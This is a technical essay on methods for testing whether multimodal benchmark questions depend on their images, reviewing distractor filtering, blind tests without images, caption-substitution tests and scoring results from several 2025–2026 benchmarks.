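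The resampling lowered the Qwen guesser's accuracy from 36.5% to 21.4%. The accuracy of Gemma 4, which played no part in the filtering, went from 23.2% to 22.9%. Perez and colleagues reasonably take Gemma's low score as evidence that the questions are hard for more than just Qwen. But Gemma's score was almost as low before the resampling, so the resampling seems to have removed little that a different model could exploit.

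Six surgeons then reviewed 602 of the surviving questions and approved 340 (56.5%). The most common written reason for rejection was that a question was ambiguous or had more than one right answer. This is likely when a model works from a transcript, because the lecturer may mention only one of two equally visible instruments, and the model can then offer the other as a wrong option. On 74 questions that two surgeons judged independently, they agreed 70.3% of the time. Random approval at the same overall rate would give about 51% agreement. Only one surgeon reviewed each question for the benchmark, so a different reviewer would probably have rejected some of the 340.

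### What the stages changed

Perez and colleagues measured the effect of the pipeline by training a vision-language model on each version of the data and testing it on the finished benchmark.

| Training data | Questions | With video | Without video | Multimodal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distractors | 176,600 | 22.4% | 13.7% | 8.7 points |
| Rewritten distractors | 176,600 | 39.5% | 22.7% | 16.8 points |
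| After blind filtering | 76,000 | 48.2% | 19.1% | 29.1 points |

At the second stage, accuracy with video rose by 17 points and blind accuracy by 9, and the gain from video almost doubled. Training on the rewritten options improved the model's accuracy in both conditions, so it would be wrong to say that this step removed its reliance on text. Only the filtering stage raised accuracy with video while lowering blind accuracy.

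Part of the improvement may also come from similarity between training and test data, since the second-stage method produced the benchmark's options. The model trained on the first version could have learned to choose the longest option, which doesn't help when the options have matching lengths. Its blind accuracy was close to the chance level of 14.6%.

The last row describes the full model, which was also trained on 5.5 million questions from public surgical datasets. A model trained only on the filtered questions scored 44.1% with video and 22.1% without, a gain of about 22 points. If the first two models did not use the public data, it is fairer to compare them with this model, and by that comparison the filter hardly changed accuracy without video. Either way, training on the filtered questions, which were fewer than half of the total, gave a better model than training on all of them.

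### Scores on the finished benchmark

Of the 340 questions, 299 count towards accuracy. The other 41 ask for a written summary, which a language model grades. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for accuracy with video.

| | With video | Interval | Without video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 64.9% | 59.5–70.2% | not tested | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 46.8–57.9% | 31.8% | 20.4 points |
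| SUREON's own model | 48.2% | 42.5–53.8% | 19.1% | 29.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 41.1–52.5% | 25.8% | 21.1 points |
| Gemma 4 | 35.8% | 30.4–41.1% | 21.4% | 14.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.1% | 28.8–39.5% | 27.8% | 6.3 points |

The intervals are too wide to rank the top three models, though the surgeons' lead over all of them is statistically significant. Gemini's blind accuracy is well above chance and implies that it could answer about 20% of the questions from the text alone. All the guessers used for filtering were versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, so it isn't surprising that they missed questions Gemini could answer.

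On 37 questions about why a surgeon performed an action, Gemini scored 56.8% with the video and 59.5% without it, while surgeons who watched the video scored 35.1%. Individual categories have only 29–37 questions each, with intervals of about 14 points either way, but matching the answer key here still seems to depend more on picking a plausible explanation than on anything visible. Perez and colleagues suggest that the surgeons did poorly because the questions were often outside their specialties and an action's purpose is hard to infer. That could explain the surgeons' score, but not why Gemini did just as well without the video.

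### Rewriting options in MicroVQA

Burgess and colleagues began with better material, since twelve biologists spent 30–40 minutes on each question. They first corrected the form of the options. An expert converted 50 questions by hand, following the rules for medical exams, and an automatic search then found a prompt that reproduced this style. The length ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.87, but GPT-4o's score with the images fell only from 85.1% to 79.7%, so unequal length can't have been the main reason the questions were easy.

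The next step, RefineBot, works on one question at a time. A language model answers without the image and explains how it did so. A second prompt rewrites the question and its distractors so that this strategy no longer works, and a third checks that the question and right answer still mean the same thing. The cycle repeats up to five times. A question passed only if both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong, and the biologist who wrote it reviewed the final version.

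In one example, a microscope image of a neuron shows odd "eye-ball" shapes, which are ice from the preparation of the sample. GPT-4o guessed this because the other options fitted the description less well. The rewritten question replaced "eye-ball" with "spherical" and added air bubbles and clumps of protein as wrong options, since both could plausibly be round. Another wrong option, changes during cell division, is weak because mature neurons don't divide. The rewriting model included it as an "unrelated phenomenon" meant to confuse a guesser.

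RefineBot made the benchmark much harder without clearly making it more dependent on the images. Claude's accuracy without images fell from 88.4% on the first conversion to 46.0% on the final version, but its accuracy with images fell almost as much, from 91.4% to 51.7%. Its gain from seeing the images therefore rose only from 3.0 to 5.8 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 6.1 to 3.8. Given only the options, seven models scored 32% to 44%, compared with 22% by chance. Some of this leakage comes from questions that never passed RefineBot and kept their earlier options.

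Burgess and colleagues reply that a good guess does not make the image irrelevant, and that half of the 30 errors they examined came from misreading the picture. These errors suggest that many of the questions models get wrong need the image, but they are little evidence about the questions models get right. The small gain is a reason to doubt that those questions need it.

### AutoConverter and the risk of options that are too good

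*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoConverter, a system that bases wrong options on likely mistakes. It gives GPT-4o the image, question and answer, and asks for wrong options that would follow from a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or a bias in the question. It then uses further prompts to criticise the options and select the hardest. One question asks for the radius of a circle whose diameter is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with shorter sides of 8 and 15. The answer is 8.5, and AutoConverter's wrong options include 17, from forgetting to halve the diameter, and 23, from adding the two sides.

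This works well when mistakes follow clear steps. It is less convincing for a painting that "focuses on the idea of Manifest Destiny", the 19th-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across the continent. AutoConverter's wrong options are untouched landscapes, the sublime in nature, and natural beauty and wilderness. These mean nearly the same thing, so a guesser can reject all three and choose the odd one out. Someone looking at the painting might also reasonably defend any of them.

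The main objection to tuning options against a model is that a distractor may also be correct. Such a distractor will attract a good guesser, and the search will count this as a success. In AutoConverter's ablation on MMMU, four models averaged 46.0% accuracy with simple model-written distractors and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Without the step that repairs ambiguous options, the average fell to 37.8%, but GPT-4o's rating of the questions' correctness also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28 out of 5. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with more than one right answer. The models saw the images in all these tests, so the scores don't show whether the options give away the right answer less often.

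The correctness ratings are useful for deciding which questions to review. People who checked 2,400 questions judged 95% of those rated 5 to be correct, 84% of those rated 4 and 51% of those rated 1. More than half the errors came from the original answer key.

Tuning can also penalise the model used as the guesser. After RefineBot, GPT-4o scored 45.6% on MicroVQA, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 46.2%. The difference is small, but a builder can avoid this possible bias by tuning against models that won't appear in the results, and should test the finished options on another model family.

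People should review the questions after the last change to the options. They should answer each question before seeing the key, because a second right answer is easier to overlook when the first is already marked. The surgeons who reviewed SUREON saw the marked answer from the start.

### What open-ended answers cost

Removing the options eliminates all of these clues but brings back the problem of scoring free-form answers. Simple matching rules take little compute but can fail badly. Zhang, Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o's short answers scored 32% under the official rules of a popular dataset, and 88% after people corrected the scoring errors. Across 12 models, the rankings from the rules had a correlation of only 0.09 with those from a more reliable model-based grader.

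A language model can grade more sensibly, but its standards may change between versions. Two versions of GPT-4o ranked the same 12 models identically on another benchmark, yet one gave scores about 6% higher. Zhang, Su and colleagues see this as a reason to convert open questions to multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because a grader that has the reference answer only needs to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On mathematics questions, a small open model's grades had an agreement score of 0.97 with rule-based checking, where 1 is perfect, while multiple-choice results for the same questions reached only 0.26. Chandak and colleagues also found that such grading costs no more than running a multiple-choice test. Since the grader can be a small open model, a benchmark builder can publish the exact version and avoid changes in grading between releases.

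The question must then have one specific answer. For "What is the kettle standing on?", the benchmark would need to specify whether "the worktop" is acceptable. Kołos and colleagues state the required format in each question and accept only listed answers, so scoring is repeatable, but a valid synonym can be marked wrong. Long answers are harder to score. When three people graded 44 surgical summaries for SUREON, pairs of graders agreed only 64.5% of the time on average, so an automatic grader would have no clear standard to match.

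## Testing questions with the image removed

Once the questions and options are final, the builder can run a blind test. The test takes few resources, but the result depends heavily on the prompt, settings and choice of model. Several common mistakes lower the blind score and make a benchmark look better than it is.

### The steps

1. Run the benchmark with the images, and save the exact text and settings of every request.
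2. Send the same requests again with only the image taken out. Keep the instructions, reasoning setting, length limit and scoring rules the same.
3. Put the options in a new random order for each attempt, using the same orders with and without images.
4. Make several attempts at each question (five, for example).
5. Sort the replies into right, wrong, refused and unreadable. The last group includes replies that ran into the length limit.
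6. Compare the blind accuracy with the chance level, and with the score from always choosing a standing option such as "None of the above".

Kołos and colleagues followed the second step for their Polish benchmark, leaving the prompt and the scoring unchanged. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93.7% of 79 selected questions correctly with their images and 48.1% without. However, the two runs also had different reasoning levels and length limits, so, as the paper acknowledges, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image.

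It isn't always possible to use the same settings with and without images. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes kept generating text until it reached the limit. They compared the two levels on a few datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy. They also found that reasoning raised accuracy both with and without images, so a test without images is likely to miss some questions that can be answered from the text alone if reasoning is turned off.

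### Lucky guesses and refusals

Repeating a question helps to rule out lucky guesses, because a model that picks at random among four options gets all three attempts right only 1.6% of the time. But models seldom guess at random. A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, with no relation to the correct one, will be right on every attempt for about 250 of 1,000 questions. Shuffling the options doesn't prevent this, because a model that tends to answer "yellow" can choose it in any position.

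A model's total score without the images has to be compared with chance. On 1,000 four-option questions, random guessing scores between about 22.3% and 27.7% in 95% of cases. On 100 questions the range is about 16.5% to 33.5%, so a small benchmark can contain many questions that are answerable without the image, and the test can fail to detect this. Repeated attempts don't reliably narrow these ranges, because they add no new questions.

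Repeated runs with the images are also useful, because some models give different answers to the same input. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models on driving decisions based on pictures of the road. Kimi K3 changed its decision 79.2% of the time when given the same picture again. If such a model changes its answer after the image is removed, that is weak evidence that it was using the image.

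Refusals can hide a leak. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 180 of the other 400 right. Its blind accuracy is 18%, below the 25% expected by chance, even though it got 45% of the questions it attempted right. Crediting the refused questions at the chance rate adds 150 right answers and raises its accuracy to 33%. This is a fairer comparison with chance, but 33% may still be too low, because the model might have done better than chance on the questions it refused.

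A few control questions that need no image, such as what a kettle is used for, show whether the model will answer at all without one. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, for example, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its free-form accuracy on ordinary visual questions without images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored exactly zero on a task that tests visual grounding, the ability to connect words to parts of a picture. The zero is informative because both models answered other questions without images.

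### No image, a blank one or a different picture

Some models do not accept a request without an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black picture for every model and calls this condition "no-image". It also tests pictures with the top half blacked out and pictures mixed in equal parts with random noise. These last two conditions measure how well a model handles a damaged picture. They are not blind tests, because they do not destroy the whole picture.

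Replacing the image with a black picture differs from removing it, because the model may reasonably base its answer on the black picture. Asked what colour the kettle is, it may say black, and asked whether there is a clock tower, it may say no. The second answer would be right for every question of that kind whose key is "no". Random noise has a similar effect. When Tong and colleagues used it in the experiment described earlier, the models chose "None of the above" for more than half of the questions.

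The driving study measured how much these choices matter. For SmolVLM, a small open model, replacing the road with a grey rectangle left 90.3% of the decisions unchanged, but omitting the image left only 9.7% unchanged. The table shows the same measure for three larger models, each tested on 144 pictures.

| Share of decisions unchanged | Blank image | Noise | No image | A different road scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
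| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Cosmos3 | 22.2% | 9.0% | 22.2% | 47.9% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |

MiniCPM changed its decision every time the road was removed, so by the first three tests it depends entirely on the image. But it made almost the same decision when one road was swapped for another, which the blank-image test could not reveal. These figures measure agreement between decisions, not accuracy, but with any visual question, a model's response to a missing image can be mistaken for use of what the image shows.

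The best way to run a blind test of the questions is to send no image, if the model allows it. If it doesn't, the builder can send a plain canvas and repeat the test with a second colour to see whether the canvas affects the answers. An unrelated photograph is a poor substitute because it supplies false evidence. For example, a model that would correctly guess "yellow" for a question about the colour of bananas may answer "green" if shown a photograph of green ones. Swapping pictures is better for testing whether a model uses the image. The published results should name the method used, since "no image" can mean several different things.

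### Models that describe pictures they did not receive

The finding mentioned earlier, that leading models describe absent pictures over 60% of the time, comes from a test called Phantom-0. Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 open-ended questions for it in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the models each question without an image or further instructions, then used GPT-5 to check whether the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. They counted a reply that did neither as a "mirage".

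Adding a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most of the models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

These rates may be slightly too high. GPT-5, the judge, was not told to check whether the reply described an image, so it could also have counted a refusal on other grounds, such as not wanting to interpret a medical scan, as a mirage. Still, there are enough examples to leave little doubt that the behaviour is common. It also creates a risk for the run with images, because the reply may look normal even when an image fails to upload. The builder should check the logs to confirm that every request in that run included its image.

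### Whether to tell the model that the image is missing

Phantom-0 shows that models invent pictures, but not whether this helps them choose the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested that with GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions. In one condition, they used the normal prompt without the image. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and give its reason.

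Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the normal prompt in 23 subjects, lower in 5, and the same in 2. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in a thousand, so the difference is probably real.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model is told to guess, it answers cautiously based on the obvious clues in the question, but when it answers as if an image were present, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. They conclude that blind tests with a guessing prompt, which many benchmark builders use to find bad questions, underestimate how many questions models can answer without images.

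That practical conclusion follows from the scores, whatever the cause. The explanation is less certain, and Asadi and colleagues describe it as an inference. The guessing prompt changed several things at once: it mentioned the missing image, called for a guess and required a written reason. A model told that the image is missing may hedge or decline to choose. If the scorer marks such replies wrong, accuracy falls even though the model could have inferred just as much. Both prompts required exactly one answer, which should have limited refusals, but only a count of replies without a choice could rule this out.

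The model may also have been guessing in the ordinary way under both prompts, but making different guesses. People who write exam questions tend to choose pictures that show something unusual. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave 200 diagnoses for each of five kinds of medical image without being shown any image, and it named diseases considerably more often than normal findings. A model that answers as if it had an exam picture may therefore lean towards a striking diagnosis, which is often the right answer in an exam, while one that treats its answer as a guess may lean towards whatever is most common in hospitals. This would produce the same difference in scores even if the model reasoned the same way under both prompts.

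A fuller experiment could separate these explanations by using four prompts that vary whether the missing image is mentioned and whether the model is asked for reasons. It would compare accuracy only on questions the model answered under all four. If the gap disappeared, refusals would probably be the cause. If it remained on newly written questions as well, memorised test items could not be the cause either.

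The normal prompt is the better default because it is also used for the run with images. The guessing prompt is a useful second test for models that refuse a lot. Neither prompt should include the benchmark's name. Asadi and colleagues found that naming MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests familiarity with the dataset and is little help in judging what another model could work out from the questions. They included the name in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

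### Asking a judge whether the image is needed

Some builders ask a model to judge whether each question needs its image, rather than having it answer without the image. This avoids repeated attempts and works before the answer options exist. But a judgment can't be checked against the answer key the way an answer can, and the two methods can give different results. A sensible judge would say that the earlier question about the bananas needs the photograph, even if the obvious guess is right.

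*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 789 questions about long conversations that contain pictures. During its construction, a rule-based filter first dropped questions whose answer was clear from the conversation text alone. GPT-5.1 then read each question by itself and rejected those it judged solvable from general knowledge. A question with a likely but uncertain answer can pass this second filter, because general knowledge supports a good guess but doesn't settle the answer. Human reviewers then confirmed that the image carried information critical to the answer, but this doesn't rule out guessing either.

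*Seeing Is Solving* applies a similar rule to school mathematics. It counts a figure as required if the text lacks information needed for the solution "without added assumptions". That fairly defines what a careful student needs, but a model could still answer correctly without the figure by assuming, for example, that the triangle has a right angle.

Ren, Wang and colleagues also tested models on the 634 questions whose evidence includes images. The models received the relevant facts from the conversation as text, with or without the pictures. When the pictures were removed, GPT-5.4's score fell from 93.13% to 1.74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 89.42% to 1.89%. The researchers take this as confirmation that the questions require visual evidence.

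Without the images, both models scored well below what guessing should produce, so their scores don't show that the questions can't be guessed. Of the 634 questions, 91 ask which of two periods was longer, and guessing on those alone should have produced about 45 right answers. The models got only about 11 and 12 right across all 634. The benchmark also classifies about 116 questions as ones where the image only supports or clarifies something a strong text-only model might guess. The models almost certainly declined to answer most of the time, perhaps partly because other questions in the benchmark have "not mentioned" as the right answer. The test is therefore good evidence that both models can detect when information is missing, but it is only weak evidence of how well they could guess without it.

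A judge is still useful as a first pass, since it can filter out questions that obviously don't need the image with little effort and give a reason for each. It would help to request its most likely answer and a probability as well as a verdict. The builder can then compare that answer with the key, so the judge also serves as a simple blind test.

### When the tester is too weak

A blind score near chance is good evidence that questions need the image only if the model being tested is good at guessing. In *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) tested a video benchmark of 4,853 questions about 52.9 hours of recordings from camera glasses. A model wrote the questions from text descriptions and transcripts of the recordings, and a second model checked, among other things, that the answer couldn't be inferred from the question and options. They ran the blind test with Qwen3-8B,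 a text-only model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,017 questions from one of the ten participants. It scored 23.8%, against a nominal chance level of 25%, and did not score meaningfully above chance in any category. They conclude that the questions reveal very little about their answers.

Qwen3-8B couldn't exploit these questions under that prompt, but a leading model might, as the surgical benchmark SUREON illustrated.

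The answer options add another problem, because the fourth is always that the question cannot be answered, and for some questions this is correct. A cautious model without any evidence may often choose it, and is marked wrong whenever the recording does contain the answer. Suppose that a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. A model that never chooses the fourth option and picks at random among the others will score 26.7%. A model that chooses the fourth option 80% of the time, regardless of the question, earns 16 points from the unanswerable questions. To reach 23.8% overall, it must be right on about 49% of the answerable questions it attempts, compared with 33% for random choice among the other three options. Similar scores can therefore come from a benchmark whose questions can be partly answered without the recording and from one whose questions can't. Reporting how often the model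 chose the fourth option, and its accuracy on the other questions, would distinguish the two.

Alam and colleagues also compare the blind score with the scores of systems with access to the recordings, such as 41.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 61.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Those systems received speech transcripts as well as pictures, and the blind model received neither, so the difference doesn't show how much the pictures contributed. Many of the questions ask what somebody said, and the transcript may be enough to answer them. A third run with transcripts but no pictures would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the transcripts.

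Choosing the model with the highest score on the benchmark as the tester isn't a complete solution. On the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used for the prompt comparison, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with images, but less accurate without them:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, right without images | Gemini 3 Pro, right without images |
|---|---|---|---|
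| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 468 | 335 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 984 | 758 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 858 | 772 |

The newer model may have declined to answer more often, or the older one may have had more exposure to these datasets in training. Either way, a benchmark builder who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have considerably underestimated how many questions could be answered without the image. It makes sense to test with at least two strong models from different developers and to use a small model only as an inexpensive first check.

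### Image files that the model can still read

Removing the image from the prompt is not enough if the model can still access it another way. This matters most when the model is an agent that can open files and run code. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models tools for running code and inspecting images, and tests them on 161 tasks about scientific images. In one task, models had to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in an image of a laboratory gel. Claude Sonnet 5.5 enlarged the image, measured the positions of the reference bands and calculated a weight of 48.7 kilodaltons, within the correct range of 40–50.

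Claude also looked at the enlarged image, so this didn't test reading a picture through code alone. But the measurement was arithmetic on pixel positions, and a text-only model can also write a program for that. A model without native vision may therefore still be able to get information from an image if the file is in its working directory.

Even a tool for reading text files may be enough for a model to recognise a picture. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) wrote the colour values of a small picture into a text file as a long list of numbers, without its width or height. They told GPT-6 Astra to use no tools except those needed to read the file, and did not mention playing cards. Its best guess, the jack of spades, was correct. It succeeded again when they changed the picture's width from 100 pixels to 94, so it had not just assumed a round number. The result shows that a model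 can recognise a picture that never passed through its image encoder. It doesn't show that a text-only model could do the same, because Astra was trained on images, and it covers only one model and one well-known card.

In the safest blind test, the model has no tools. If the benchmark needs tools, the builder should delete the image files from the test environment, along with any thumbnails and saved descriptions, and remove links and revealing file names from the prompt. The builder should also turn off internet access, because a model may be able to find a published picture from the wording of the question, and check the tool logs for attempts to do so.

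## Testing questions with a caption in place of the image

A blind test removes the whole picture, so it can't distinguish a question that needs one obvious fact about the picture from one that needs a close look. The earlier question about the colour of the green bananas passes this test because the obvious guess is wrong, but the caption "green bananas beside a blue kettle" is enough to answer it. A benchmark full of such questions could pass every check in the previous section, yet a model that identified only the main contents of each picture could score close to 100%.

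A caption test finds these questions. The builder gives a text-only model each question with a written description in place of the image. The idea goes back at least to *MMMU* (2023), the college-level test, which gave text-only models either a caption or the text that software had extracted from the image.

### Running the test

In this test, a describer turns the image into text, and a reader answers the questions from that text. Usually, as in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), the describer is not given the questions, the reader stays the same throughout, and the description is the reader's only source of visual information.

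The same reader should also answer the questions with neither the image nor the caption, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the caption helped. The video benchmark *SAW-Bench* (2026) reports both a blind baseline and a caption baseline, but its blind prompt suggests looking for badly written distractors. For a fair comparison, both prompts should include such a hint or both should omit it.

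A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer-drawn scene in which a small yellow cube is partly hidden. The describer wrote that the yellow object "appears cylindrical or rounded", and the reader answered that it was a cylinder. "A small yellow cube" would have been enough, so the error came from the describer misidentifying the shape, not from difficulty in putting it into words.

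### Four kinds of description

What a right answer shows depends on who wrote the description and what they knew.

| Description | Did its writer see the question? | What a right answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The text from which a model wrote the question | No | The answer key agrees with that text |
| A short independent caption | No | The question needs only the gist of the picture |
| A long independent caption | No | A thorough description covers the answer |
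| A caption written for this question | Yes | The evidence can be put into words |

A caption can answer nearly all the questions that a model wrote from it, so a correct answer from that caption is little evidence of whether a question needs the image, but a wrong one is a useful sign that the answer key may be wrong. For *VeriSciQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from the paragraphs that discuss a figure in a scientific paper, then discarded any question that a model couldn't answer from the same paragraphs. They checked 50 of the discarded questions by hand and agreed with 36 of the rejections.

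A short caption written by an unrelated model is the best test for shallow questions. For an image of bananas and a kettle, the caption would probably give the colour of the bananas, but not the direction of the kettle's spout. A long caption might mention the spout, though perhaps not how many bananas have brown spots.

A captioning model that is given the question "How many bananas have brown spots?" can include the count in its caption. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) had GPT-4o caption the images in a set of Portuguese-language exam questions, once from the image alone and once with the question as well. The captions tended to be much shorter when the question was included, probably because GPT-4o described only what mattered for the answer. However, the captioning model may solve the problem and put the answer in the caption, so that the model reading it only has to copy it. The prompt should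 ask for the visual facts and forbid the answer, although in the banana example the count is both.

### Whether a caption-answerable question is a bad one

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model can answer a question from a caption alone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VisuLogic* that if a model can describe a picture in words and solve the problem from that description, the benchmark is mostly testing reasoning in language, not visual reasoning. They collected 1,000 puzzles about properties that are difficult to describe, such as symmetry, rotation and the folding of shapes. Eight text-only models working from GPT-4o's descriptions scored 22.8–28.0%, against 24.9% for random choice.

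That result is weaker support than it seems, because giving models the images didn't help either. Four leading vision-language models of early 2025 scored 26.3–28.1% with the images, while people scored 51.4%. GPT-4o, one of the four, scored 26.3%, so it may well have missed the patterns it had to describe. A caption test can show that captions leave out needed information only if some model can answer the questions with the image.

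The opposing argument is that a good caption contains visual evidence, because somebody had to look at the picture to write it. A correct answer from the caption shows only that what they saw can be put into words. This must be true of most visual questions, since their answers are in words. A question therefore shouldn't be deleted just because some caption is enough to answer it. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can read a receipt or find a fault in a circuit board, a written account of the receipt or the fault is what a user wants.

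The objection to questions that can be answered from a caption is stronger when the caption is short and its writer didn't know the question. Such questions test only whether a model has noticed what anyone would mention first. A few are harmless, but a benchmark made mostly of them can't support a claim about detailed perception. It makes sense to label each question with the least informative description that is enough to answer it, and to limit the share of questions that need only a short caption.

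### CaptionQA: grading captions by what they can answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their benchmark, *CaptionQA*, on the second view. They grade a caption by how well a reader can answer questions using the caption instead of the picture. The benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images cover four areas: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might encounter. For each area, experts working with GPT-5 listed the kinds of information a user might need, such as the material of an object or the headers of a table. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each image, one kind of information at a time.

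Yang, Liu and colleagues had the text-only model Qwen2.5-72B attempt every question ten times without the image, with the options in a new order each time. They discarded the questions it answered correctly more often than a threshold slightly above chance. They told the model in the prompt that it couldn't see the image, and Asadi and colleagues found that doing this can lower blind accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions with the image. If both chose the answer in the key, the question entered the benchmark directly, and people reviewed the rest. In samples of 50 questions per area, this stage raised the share of correct questions from 86–88% to 95–100%.

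Qwen2.5-72B is also the reader in the finished test. Its scores are easier to interpret because it has already failed to guess these answers reliably, but a stronger reader might still guess many of them. Except on yes/no questions, the reader can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", and it did so 92.61% of the time when it had no caption. This choice scores slightly more than a random guess would on average. On a question with four ordinary options it scores 0.30 points, so an empty caption would score about 30% on such questions.

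The table gives the scores of captions that three models wrote under four prompts. The average caption lengths come from the supplement to *CaptionQA* and cover all the models tested.

| Prompt | Average length | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.1V-9B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short caption | 22 words | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47.1% |
| "Describe this image in detail" | 356 words | 79.0% | 84.3% | 66.0% |
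| Very long caption | 510 words | 81.0% | 85.8% | 68.8% |
| List of topics to cover | 650 words | 80.2% | 76.2% | 62.9% |

The scores for short captions overstate how many questions can be answered from the gist of an image. On four-option questions, a reader can score 54% by getting only about 34% of the answers right and declining the rest. Most of these questions therefore seem to need more than a one-line caption. Detailed captions led to much higher scores, reaching 90.3% with those from GPT-5, which wrote each caption without being shown the 50 or so questions it would be used to answer.

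Making captions longer than a few hundred words added almost nothing. Giving the describer a list of topics usually made the captions worse, and Yang, Liu and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5 filled in the list like a form. Benchmark builders who want a strong long-caption test should therefore just ask for a detailed caption.

Models did better when they saw the images themselves. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of questions correctly with the images, about 9 points more than the reader did with GPT-5's captions. Some of that lead comes from how the benchmark was made, since most questions were included because GPT-5 had answered them correctly with the image. The lead was 5.0 points on shopping pages and 13.8 on robot scenes. Longer captions helped less on robot scenes, so short captions don't explain the whole gap there. Captions written for each question would help show whether the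 missing details are hard to express or the describer left them out.

The result of the caption test depends heavily on which model writes the captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but the reader's scores with their captions were 17.2 points apart. A benchmark builder who used LLaVA's captions would conclude that many more questions need the image than one who used Claude's. The test needs at least one strong captioning model, and a question that the reader fails with one model's caption should be retried with another's.

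### Comparing the image, a caption and no image

Fu, Yang and colleagues tested eight open vision-language models on questions from nine benchmarks. Each model received the questions with the image, with a short caption by InternVL3-14B in its place, and with no image, a white image or random noise. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Testing the same model under every condition avoids comparing one model that is good with text to another that is poor with images.

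Their results on MMMU are the most revealing. The accuracies below, with a caption in place of the image and with no image at all, are calculated from the ratios they published.

| Model | No image | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 49.7% | 57.9% | 48.6% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 47.6% | 57.2% | 45.3% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.0% | 53.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.3% | 53.4% | 56.2% |
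| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% |

The two InternVL3.5 models scored slightly lower with the image than without it. Fu, Yang and colleagues suggest that these models recall answers from their training and that the image interferes. That may be part of the explanation, but a caption raised the same models' accuracy by 8 to 10 points, so the pictures do contain information that helps answer the questions, and the models could use it when it was put into words. A benchmark builder who looked only at these two models' multimodal gain would have wrongly concluded that the images in MMMU contribute nothing.

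Average accuracy on CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph contains, was 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it. Replacing the image with a caption recovered most of the difference. Captions were a poorer substitute on CLEVR, which uses computer-drawn scenes, because many of its questions depend on how objects relate to each other. Accuracy on RealWorldQA was too low (5.5% with the image and 6.1% without it) to show whether its questions need the image.

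The anonymous paper *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, submitted to a 2026 conference, distinguishes more kinds of text that can replace the image. Its Vision-Stripping Test uses the same questions, scoring and text-only reader, Qwen3-8B, throughout, and changes only the information the reader is given about the image. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes the captions, and must not state the answer when it is given the question. MIA-Bench and OCR-BenchV2 use their own scores out of 100, and the other rows are accuracies in per cent.

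| Benchmark | No image | Plain text read off the image | General caption | Caption for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.2 | 44.0 | 55.4 | 51.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | 31.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| MIA-Bench (following instructions) | 51.9 | 52.4 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| OCR-BenchV2 (reading text in images) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 29.0 |

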